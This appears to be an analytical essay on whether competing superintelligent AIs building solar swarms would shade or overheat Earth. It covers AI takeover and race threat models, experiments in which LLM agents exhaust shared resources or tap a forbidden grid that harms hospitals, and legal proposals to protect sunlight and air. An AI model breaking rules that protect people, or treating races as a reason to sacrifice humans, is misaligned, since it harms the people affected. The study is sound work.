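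An AI that owned the orbits in Earth's plane would therefore bear about 170 times the average loss, though this would still be only a quarter of a percent of its energy. The loss could be much larger if the builders used very light collectors, held in place by the pressure of sunlight, and kept a permanent band empty along Earth's path. If five AIs had equal parts of the sphere and the band lay entirely within one of them, that AI would lose nearly 4 percent of its energy and the others would lose nothing. Somebody would have to compensate it or forbid it to use the band. Alternatively, the AIs could divide the orbits so that each gave up an equal part.

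One AI can intercept the sunlight that others leave for Earth. If a swarm of collectors enclosed the Sun except for a gap to let light reach Earth, the beam through that gap would be the only strong sunlight outside the swarm. It would carry about 270 million times as much power as humanity uses, and an AI with no orbits near the Sun might want some of it. That AI could take most of the beam harmlessly, because most of it misses Earth. But near the Lagrange point between Earth and the Sun, 560 million square kilometres of collectors, about a thousandth of the area the other AIs would have kept clear, would put the whole planet in darkness.

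Every AI that could reach the space between Earth and the Sun would therefore have to cooperate. If five AIs had equal shares of evenly spread collectors, and one never turned its collectors edge-on, that AI would block about a fifth of Earth's sunlight. By not turning them, it would gain an average of seven minutes of power a year from each collector. Even a small penalty would outweigh that gain, but somebody would have to care enough to impose it.

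### A few days' lead

Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that an AI at war may have to develop quickly, or seize resources from people, to win. Developing a couple of days faster hardly changes the total resources the AIs will eventually have, but it can give one of them a much larger share.

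An AI that moves into space early to spare Earth could fall far behind a rival that stays. Suppose two AIs start with industries of equal size, which double every 12 days on Earth and every 15 days in space. One stays on Earth for ten doublings, which take 120 days, and then moves into space. The other moves at once, so its ten doublings take 150 days. In the extra 30 days, the first AI's industry doubles twice more in space, making it four times as large as the other's.

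If the two AIs then divide the universe in proportion to their size, the one that spared Earth gets a fifth of it instead of half, a loss of 60 percent. If both had waited a month, they would have lost only about one part in 65 billion, at Ord's rate. Faster growth doesn't help the careful AI. If it doubles every 15 hours and its rival every 12, its delay is only 30 hours, but its rival still ends up four times as large.

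An AI that would gladly give up a billionth of its resources for people might still reasonably refuse to spare Earth during a race with other AIs. If sparing Earth left it smaller than a rival that could then destroy it, it would lose everything, including any power to protect people later.

Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. That would shorten the race, but people's survival would then depend on what the winner cared about. Redwood Research considers a race dangerous only if the AIs can't coordinate and keeping people alive would take a substantial share of a contestant's resources. It adds that fast expansion would happen even if only some of the AIs wanted it, unless the others made a deal with them or fought them.

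### Does competition wear away slight caring?

A race could also change which AIs exist. If AIs build successors with slightly different aims, most resources will end up with the kinds that gather them fastest. Any kind that spends resources on people will fall behind, so after many generations there may be little concern for people left, even if the first AIs cared slightly.

How quickly this happens depends on how much concern for people slows an AI's growth. A swarm at Mercury's distance has to double about 55 times to grow from one square kilometre to a complete sphere. If AIs that spared Earth took 15 days to double and their rivals took 12, the rivals would be about 2,000 times larger when they completed their sphere. If sparing Earth slowed growth by only a billionth, the AIs that did so would fall behind by less than one part in 20 million. Competition is therefore a serious threat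 to concern for people only when that concern slows growth by much more than this.

A patient AI could protect its values by expanding as ruthlessly as its rivals and acting on its concern for people only once it was secure. But people might not survive until then. The AI might also lose that concern by accident while redesigning itself, because selection wouldn't preserve a motive that never affected growth.

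### Could the AIs reach an agreement?

It would be foolish for superintelligences to fight over a resource until they had ruined it, and AIs might be much better than people at making and keeping agreements to avoid this. They could inspect each other's code, or hand a decision to a program they had all checked. If they all agreed to slow down by a month, none of them would lose any of its share, and the race would no longer be a reason to ruin Earth.

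Today's models don't cooperate automatically. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in four games where each player can gain at the others' expense. In the ordinary versions, the models consistently chose not to cooperate. They cooperated most when they could sign contracts that promised payments for particular actions, or let a mediator act for everyone who had chosen to use it. Playing repeatedly also helped, but much less when partners changed.

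The researchers then simulated a population in which more successful strategies spread. With these mechanisms in place, cooperation became more common. Competition can therefore reward restraint when cooperating benefits those who do it. But the models were cooperating with players who could reward them in return, and people might have nothing to offer them.

People might not need to take part in the negotiations if one of the AIs cared about them. To compensate four equal partners for losing one part in 73,000 of their light through a gap left for Earth, that AI would have to give up about one part in 18,000 of its own. This share could fall towards one part in 550 million if the swarm's owners also caught the light that passed through the gap but missed Earth. AIs dividing up a whole solar system would have many other things to bargain over, and might include the gap as a minor concession.

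The same approach wouldn't work for heat in the five-AI game. Going from 900 units to the limit for people would reduce the other four AIs' total output by 147, and the caring AI would produce only 53.

An AI that cared about people might have to pay each of the others far more than it would lose by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, because any one of them could shade Earth by itself. An AI that knew another cared about people could even threaten to block the sunlight unless it was paid. The AI that cared would do better to get a binding rule accepted early, before any of the others had collectors they could use as a threat.

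### How language models treat a shared resource

The main experiments began with GovSim, a simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced to test whether AI agents could preserve a shared resource. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. Each agent can take ten tons a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below five tons, it never recovers. Across all three versions of the game, GPT-4o, the best of fifteen models, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs. Most of the models never did. Agents did better when they could talk, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

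Newer models can still fail to preserve a shared resource when it is scarce. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four copies of one model share an energy reserve that partly refilled itself. The copies couldn't communicate, and each was told to keep its own electricity running. Across 180 runs with three model families, the copies preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as they needed. When they needed 20 percent more than the fastest possible refill, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs at low reasoning effort. More reasoning helped Gemini considerably but not GPT or Grok.

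The agents could have avoided this by using less. The researchers calculated that even selfish players would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round 95 percent as much as the one before, but not if they valued it 90 percent as much. The models therefore behaved like impatient players, though the experiment can't show whether they were impatient or planned badly.

Larger groups of AI agents can do much worse than small ones. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for several games, then simulated users copying the kinds of strategy that earned more. On a scale from 0 percent for the group's worst possible result to 100 percent for its best, groups of four sharing a resource scored 91 percent and groups of 64 scored 15 percent. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents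 can worsen collective outcomes*, found that more sophisticated agents could help or harm the group, depending on how much of the resource there was for each agent.

Unequal power is another danger. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested groups of four agents sharing a resource. In some runs, one agent was a "king" who could see what the others had taken and then take everything that remained. GPT-5 agents preserved the resource in all five runs as equals, but in none of the runs with a king. GPT-4o agents preserved it in all five runs both with and without a king, so a powerful agent doesn't always ruin a commons, but the others depend on its restraint.

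Rules and leaders can help. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) found that groups did best under policies set by elected leaders. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of five agents sharing a fishery write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted without anyone starving rose from 52.5 percent without laws to 75 percent with them, though this could be chance given the number of comparisons. When there weren't enough fish for everyone, the share rose only from zero to 2.5 percent.

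Rehm also had agents vote repeatedly on a law that would expel a member. It passed 8 percent of the time when the preview of its effects named a member who would have to leave at once, and 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no effects. This is worrying for people on Earth because a treaty about orbits could doom them decades later without mentioning them.

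In all of these experiments, the agents who could ruin the resource were also the ones who would suffer if they did. GovSim has a version in which factory owners pollute a shared river, but it doesn't include anyone living downstream.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) did include outsiders. Four agents needed one unit of power per turn to survive for 13 turns. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a power grid, which gave them ten units at a time. Their instructions said that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that tapping it was forbidden and directly harmed people. Even in the hardest version, all four could survive if they shared the battery equally.

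The study covered 11 models and 570 runs, and the models behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it an average of 31.3 times per run when power was scarce. It still did so 19.7 times per run when the agents began with enough to survive, so it was harming people without needing to. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, messages that simulated guilt after each violation cut the rate of tapping under scarcity from 69 percent of the agents' turns to 15 percent.

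These models are old, and their results varied so much that they are weak evidence of what a future AI would do. The agents were also breaking an explicit rule, after a clear warning about whom they would hurt. With sunlight in space, an AI might have no rule to break, and it would have to consider the effect on people unprompted.

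## Do people have a legal claim to sunlight and air, and would a stronger one help?

People have some legal claims to sunlight and air, but the claims are weakest where an AI economy could do the most damage. Some landowners can sue a neighbour who blocks their light, and states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, but no law clearly stops anyone from shading Earth. Stronger rights would help if people could use them to stop construction early, while governments still had the power to enforce them. Once governments lost that power, the rights would help only if AIs had their own reasons to respect them.

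### Light on land

In England, an owner whose windows have had daylight for 20 years can usually acquire a right to light across the neighbouring land. In a 1904 case, the Lord Chancellor called light "the common property of all" and said that nobody owns it. The right covers only enough light for the ordinary use of the building, so courts consider how much light remains rather than how much a neighbour has taken.

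A recent example is the High Court of Justice's *Kevin Cooper v Ludgate House Limited* (2025). A developer had put up Arbor, a 19-storey office block near the Thames, as the first part of a larger scheme. The judge found that once the rest was built, most of Stephen and Jennifer Powell's flat and Kevin Cooper's main bedroom would be too dark for ordinary use without lamps. Both men said they wanted their light, not money. The judge awarded money anyway, because cutting Arbor back would have been very wasteful and the developer could probably have replaced it with an equally large building that the neighbours had no power to stop.

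To set the amount, the judge imagined the deal the two sides would have made before construction. Building Arbor to its full height was worth about £30 million to the developer. He thought the developer would have offered an eighth of that, £3.75 million, to everyone with a claim, and that a third of this would have gone to the two flats, with £725,000 for the Powells and £525,000 for Cooper. He considered both sums high for the harm involved and reduced them to £500,000 and £350,000, together less than 3 percent of the developer's gain. Even so, Maitland Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Cooper v Ludgate House Limited* describes the Powells' award as probably the largest ever in a right-to-light case.

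American courts have mostly given landowners less. *Fountainebleau Hotel Corp. v. Forty-Five Twenty-Five, Inc* (1959), decided by the District Court of Appeal of Florida, concerned two luxury hotels in Miami Beach. The Fontainebleau was building a 14-storey tower that would shade the Eden Roc's swimming pool from about two o'clock on winter afternoons. A lower court stopped the work on the principle that nobody may use their property to injure another. The appeal judges reversed this, holding that an owner has to respect only a neighbour's legal rights and that the Eden Roc had no right to light from across the Fontainebleau's land. They also held that a useful building was lawful even if its owner had put it up partly for spite.

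The Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided the other way in *Prah v. Maretti* (1982). Glenn Prah heated his house with solar collectors, and his neighbour was about to build a house that would shade them. The court observed that earlier judges had thought of sunlight as a pleasure or a substitute for lamps, whereas Prah was using it for energy. It let him sue for nuisance, the legal term for unreasonable interference with someone's use of their land, but left open whether he should win. Wisconsin later went further with a statute, *Obstruction of solar or wind energy system*, which makes a structure on nearby land a nuisance if it interferes with a solar energy system that was there first.

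None of this would do much against a Dyson swarm. The English right burdens only particular neighbouring land, and a swarm in space would not be on any. The loss of light would also meet the English test only late. Under the Mercury plan, Earth would have lost only about 5 percent of its sunlight three years before the end, and most rooms would still be bright enough to read in.

### Would shading Earth break space law?

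The main legal texts on outer space are in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars any country from appropriating outer space by claiming sovereignty, using it or occupying it. A state therefore can't own the space near the Sun, but the treaty doesn't stop anyone from putting solar collectors there, because Article I makes space free for all states to use. Under Article VIII, putting the collectors in space wouldn't change who owned them.

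Article IX looks more promising. It requires states to act in space with "due regard to the corresponding interests" of other states, and staying alive is surely an interest. But its more specific duties fit this case badly. States must avoid harmful changes to Earth's environment that result from "the introduction of extraterrestrial matter," and a swarm that shades Earth doesn't introduce any. They must also consult each other before an activity that might interfere with other countries' use of space. Because that rule protects uses of space, a company with solar satellites could invoke it more easily than a wheat farmer could.

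The Liability Convention of 1972 gives people a better claim. A state that launches an object into space is liable for damage it causes on Earth's surface, even if the state wasn't at fault. Damage means death, injury, harm to health, or loss of property. The definition doesn't require anything to fall, so starvation and frozen crops would seem to count. *The direct application and potential indirect contribution of space law* (Neef, 2025) concludes that space law would apply directly to a large satellite sunshade. So far, countries have thought of the convention mainly as a rule about falling debris. In 1978, for example, a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive fragments over Canada, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars.

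It is less clear that the convention covers collectors built on Mercury. A state is liable if it launches an object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. No state can have territory on Mercury, so lawyers would have to argue that a factory there was some country's facility, or that the country that launched the first machines was responsible for everything those machines made. If a misaligned AI had launched the first machines without any state's help, there might be nobody to claim against. The convention also excludes the launching state's own citizens, so Americans could not use it if the United States were liable.

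The procedure would also be too slow. The two states first negotiate for up to a year. Appointing a claims commission can take another six months, and the commission can take another year to decide. If a state made its claim when the Mercury swarm was blocking 5 percent of the sunlight, the decision would arrive when the swarm was blocking about 60 percent. Unless both states had agreed to be bound by the decision, it would only be a recommendation.

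Other treaties help little. The one on environmental modification covers only military or other hostile uses, as Legal Planet's *Solar Geoengineering and International Law* (2018) notes, so it would not apply to a swarm built for energy. In a related case, the Centre for Future Generations' *International law and SAI deployment* finds that no existing rule would effectively stop one country from spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. States control the airspace above their own territory and coastal waters, but more than half of Earth's surface lies outside those areas.

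### The duty not to harm the climate

International law protects the air better than it protects sunlight. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice unanimously issued *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). Under the opinion, states must prevent significant harm to the climate and can be legally responsible if they fail, according to IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations*.

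Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole. A country can therefore object to damage to the atmosphere without showing that it owns any of the air. This may be the duty's most useful feature for protecting an unowned commons, and it is about as close as present law comes to giving everyone a claim to something nobody owns.

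The opinion is advisory, though, so it doesn't bind states as a judgment would. It also concerns greenhouse gases, and a court would have to extend its reasoning to cover waste heat, which warms the planet without them. That seems a modest step, since the underlying duty is to prevent serious harm across borders, whatever causes it. A larger problem is that the duty falls on states. It would give a government good reason to regulate an AI company, but it wouldn't directly bind an AI that no government controlled.

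Another obstacle is attribution, which means proving that a particular activity caused a particular loss. *Liability for Solar Geoengineering* (Horton, Parker and Keith, 2015) discusses this problem in one part of the article. The cause would be obvious if a complete swarm made it dark, but if a thousand companies each released some heat or dust, a farmer with a failed harvest would struggle to show whose heat or dust was responsible.

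### Consent or compensation

A *blocking right* lets its holder stop any use they haven't agreed to, while a *compensation right* lets the use go ahead and entitles the holder only to payment afterwards. In a 1972 article, the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed called these a property rule and a liability rule.

The Powells' flat shows how much depends on which one a person has.

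| Kind of right | What the developer owes the Powells |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the flat's lower market value | £60,000 |
| Compensation at the price they might have agreed in advance | £500,000 |
| Blocking right | Whatever they would accept, if anything |

The neighbours at first had something close to a blocking right. In 2022 the local council used a planning law that lets a developer build even where this interferes with people's light. For the rest of the scheme, the neighbours can now claim only for lost market value, as in the first row. A public authority can therefore replace a blocking right with a right to compensation when it thinks a project is valuable enough.

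That may be reasonable when people would lose some daylight in a bedroom, but it fails when they would die. Suppose a company would gain $50 million by blocking the light to a valley where one farmer lives, and she would not survive. A court might value her life at $10 million and her farm at $1 million. If she had only a compensation right, the company would go ahead, pay $11 million to her relatives in the city and keep $39 million. If she had a blocking right, the company would need her consent, and she would refuse.

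If all her relatives live in the valley too, nobody survives to bring the claim, and the company keeps the whole $50 million. A right to compensation therefore deters killing less when fewer people would survive to claim it.

Even if an AI had to pay for the lives lost, it could afford to. At $10 million a life, the bill for eight billion people would be $80 quadrillion. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, the Sun puts out energy worth that much in less than a tenth of a second. Energy would be far cheaper once a swarm existed, but even at a millionth of that price, the energy the swarm collected in a day would cover the bill.

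If each of eight billion people had the right to block a project, any one of them could hold out for a fortune, and nobody could build anything. People might also sell their rights too cheaply because they were poor or badly informed. Calabresi and Melamed discussed another option, a right that nobody may sell, which is how votes work in most countries. Daylight for the whole planet seems a good candidate for such a right.

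Blocking rights also have to take effect before construction. In the Arbor case, the High Court of Justice weighed the loss of light against the damage of nearly £250 million to the developer if the building were demolished. A judge would presumably weigh billions of lives differently, but once a swarm was complete, nobody on Earth would be able to take it apart.

### A protected path for sunlight

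One possible right would require builders to keep a zone between the Sun and Earth clear. The zone would be the tapering beam described earlier, about 860,000 kilometres wide at Mercury's distance and 27,000 kilometres wide near the Lagrange point, and it would move with Earth.

The zone couldn't be empty, because satellites already pass through it. A workable rule might limit all objects together to blocking 0.01 percent of Earth's sunlight. SpaceX's million satellites would block at most 0.0008 percent, so the limit would allow a dozen fleets of that size.

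Such a low limit matters because the Mercury swarm would grow so quickly. If it multiplied by 2.7 every year, it would reach 0.01 percent about nine years before it was finished, when its builders had mined less than 2 percent of the material they needed. If the limit were 1 percent, the swarm would not reach it until Mercury was already gone.

People could detect a breach by looking for the collectors with infrared telescopes, but not by measuring daylight, since the Sun's output naturally varies by ten times as much. A swarm that caught 0.01 percent of the Sun's light and turned it into heat would be hard to miss, because it would give off more than 200,000 times as much power as the sunlight that strikes Earth. People could use the same telescopes to check a second limit, on how much of the swarm's heat reached Earth. Without that limit, a clear path for sunlight wouldn't be enough to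 keep the planet habitable.

Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no country could own the zone. But all states could agree to keep it clear, with each entitled to act against a breach, as with the duty to protect the climate. That would need a new treaty, because the current one leaves space free to use. The new treaty should also be hard to leave. A country can withdraw from the current one with a year's notice, and a swarm could nearly triple in that year.

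Texts from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs already require states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. Governments could therefore enforce the zone by refusing licences before any equipment left Earth. They could also require the first factories to build only collectors that turn edge-on when they would otherwise shade the planet. Later factories would copy this design unless an AI changed it, in which case enforcement would depend on someone else having spacecraft near the Sun.

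### A cap on heat

A second design would limit the heat that machines release on Earth and divide the total into tradable shares. If governments set the cap at ten times today's energy use, the heat would eventually warm Earth by about 0.3 °C. Each of eight billion people could receive a share of 24 kilowatts, up from the 2.4 kilowatts the average person uses now.

A fusion plant that released a gigawatt of heat would need to rent the shares of about 42,000 people. A solar farm would need shares only for the additional sunlight it absorbed, so the cap would favour cleaner sources. If rents reached one cent per kilowatt-hour, a whole share would bring in about $2,000 a year. People could then earn money from an AI economy even if their work wasn't needed.

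Trading shares would change who released the heat but not the total. Someone who sold a share foolishly would lose income, but the sale would not warm the planet, so letting people trade heat shares is safer than letting them trade away the zone. However, whoever bought up most of the shares might then press governments to raise the cap. An economy that doubled every year would reach the cap in a little over three years, and the pressure to raise it would grow from there.

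Inspectors would need to check each site, because a modest breach of the cap would be hard to detect in the total heat Earth radiates. The whole cap is only about 0.4 watts per square metre, compared with the 240 that Earth radiates. Power meters and fuel records would show how much energy a plant was using, and infrared satellites could find large undeclared plants.

The country where a plant stood would have to enforce the limit by fining the owner or shutting the plant down. Some countries would be tempted not to enforce it, because they would get all the growth and only a small part of the warming. Other governments might have to refuse to trade with them. This assumes that governments could still switch the machines off.

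### Equal shares of the air

The atmosphere weighs about 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, or 640,000 tonnes for each person. Dividing up the air itself would be pointless because it moves, but governments could divide up permission to add things to it. In *Who Owns the Sky?* (2001), the American entrepreneur Peter Barnes proposed something similar for carbon dioxide, with polluters paying into a trust and every citizen receiving an equal dividend.

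Each pollutant would need its own limit, since cutting carbon dioxide doesn't make up for losing ozone. If scientists judged 1,000 tonnes a year of alumina from burning satellites to be safe, each person's share would be an eighth of a gram. By the lower of the two earlier estimates, SpaceX's full fleet would release 180,000 tonnes, 180 times everyone's shares combined. The company would have to build a much smaller fleet, use other materials or send its old satellites away from Earth.

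Individual people would hold the shares, and a trust would rent them out each year on their behalf, because permanent sales would leave nothing for children born later. The trust would count launches and re-entries, which radar can track, because dust sampled from the upper air couldn't be traced to a particular company's satellite. Launch regulators could enforce the system by requiring a company to hold enough shares before it launched. That would put the burden on the company, whereas in the American review of SpaceX's plan, opponents had to show harm that nobody had yet measured.

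The shares would protect the ozone layer only if the limit were low enough, though, and scientists don't know how much alumina is safe. A generous limit would permit companies to damage the ozone layer, while a cautious one would at least give launch companies a reason to pay for research into the safe amount.

### Would AIs respect people's rights?

These schemes rely on governments, which a superintelligence might be able to ignore. Two proposals aim to give AIs their own reasons to obey the law.

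In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein start with an AI that is only property. If it is misaligned, its owners will want to shut it down or retrain it, so it has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to strike first. Threatening to punish such an AI does little to deter it, because it already expects people to switch it off.

They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, although both would do better with peace. In an invented example, peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual conflict is worth 1, while attacking a peaceful side is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other stays peaceful (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0).

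Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. People might supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. If years of such trade raise the value of peace from 3 points to 7, an attack worth 5 is no longer tempting. Each side would still want to attack if it expected the other to, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines for breaking a heat cap could deter it.

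But this argument applies poorly to sunlight. Salib and Goldstein say that people and AIs couldn't simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue." A contract to leave Earth its sunlight would have the same flaw. An AI that ended the peace would also gain the sunlight, so its total gain could easily exceed what it gets from trade.

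In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that property is safe when everyone expects everyone else to respect it. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution, take Alaska's trillion dollars of wealth and win any war over it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that every other owner would then wonder who was next. If AIs owned property under the same laws as people, they would have the same reason not to rob humans, even if they wanted nothing that people make.

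In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that AIs could cut off anyone who no longer produced anything. Assadi replied that each generation of AIs would expect better ones to replace it, so an AI that helped rob unproductive people would set a precedent for the same treatment when it was replaced. Filan pointed out that AIs might be much easier to upgrade than people, in which case they would have less to fear from becoming obsolete.

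Assadi says his argument holds only if there are many AIs, they cannot coordinate perfectly, and they join the human economy gradually. If one AI could defeat everyone by itself, it would have no reason to care about precedents. He puts the chance of a sudden, software-driven leap in AI ability at 5 to 10 percent. People who think such a leap is more likely should have less confidence in his plan.

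Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They aren't sure there would be more than one powerful AI, but they argue that even if there were many, the AIs could honour one another's claims and ignore ours. Similarly, seeing a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't make people think the farmer would steal a neighbour's car. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds or build a new AI that they all trusted, and people couldn't take part in either.

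Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and a jointly built AI might contain a hidden flaw. He also notes that Amazon doesn't rob ice-cream sellers, although it is far better organised than they are. But a government can punish either Amazon or the ice-cream sellers, which weakens the comparison.

History gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support. Slaveholding societies protected the property of free people for centuries while denying that protection to the people they enslaved, and free owners mostly didn't conclude that they would lose theirs next. Assadi argues that the American government hurt itself by removing the Cherokees from their land, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers. Even if he is right, the removal didn't destroy property rights among the settlers. His argument is most convincing if weak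 AIs, strong AIs and people are so mixed together in the economy that there is no obvious line between those whose property is protected and those whose property isn't.

### What if AIs do respect property?

Suppose Assadi is right, and AIs respect every property title that exists on the day they become more powerful than people. People would keep their houses, farms, savings and shares. But an AI could still carry out the Mercury plan and leave Earth dark without taking anything that belonged to anyone, so the other AIs would have no reason to fear for their own property. Waste heat from a fusion plant on its owner's land wouldn't violate anyone's title either.

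AIs that owned farmland or solar panels on Earth would lose money and might object. But their losses would probably be small compared with the value of the swarm. Its builder could compensate them, and unlike the farmer in the valley, they could survive to receive the payment.

Respect for property could even work against people. The collectors would have owners, and taking them apart to restore daylight would look like the kind of seizure Assadi expects AIs to resist. By his argument, then, respect for property would protect sunlight and heat only if people created rights to them first.

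It also affects which rights would last. AIs could own heat shares alongside people, so they would lose money if the system collapsed. They would have no financial stake in a protected zone that nobody may sell, so its survival would depend more on governments or on AIs that cared about people.

Creating that zone would be easiest now, because nobody has collectors near the Sun and a treaty would take nothing away from anyone. Under the Mercury plan, the first collectors made from the planet would reach orbit about five years after mining began. After that, any limit would cost some owner money.
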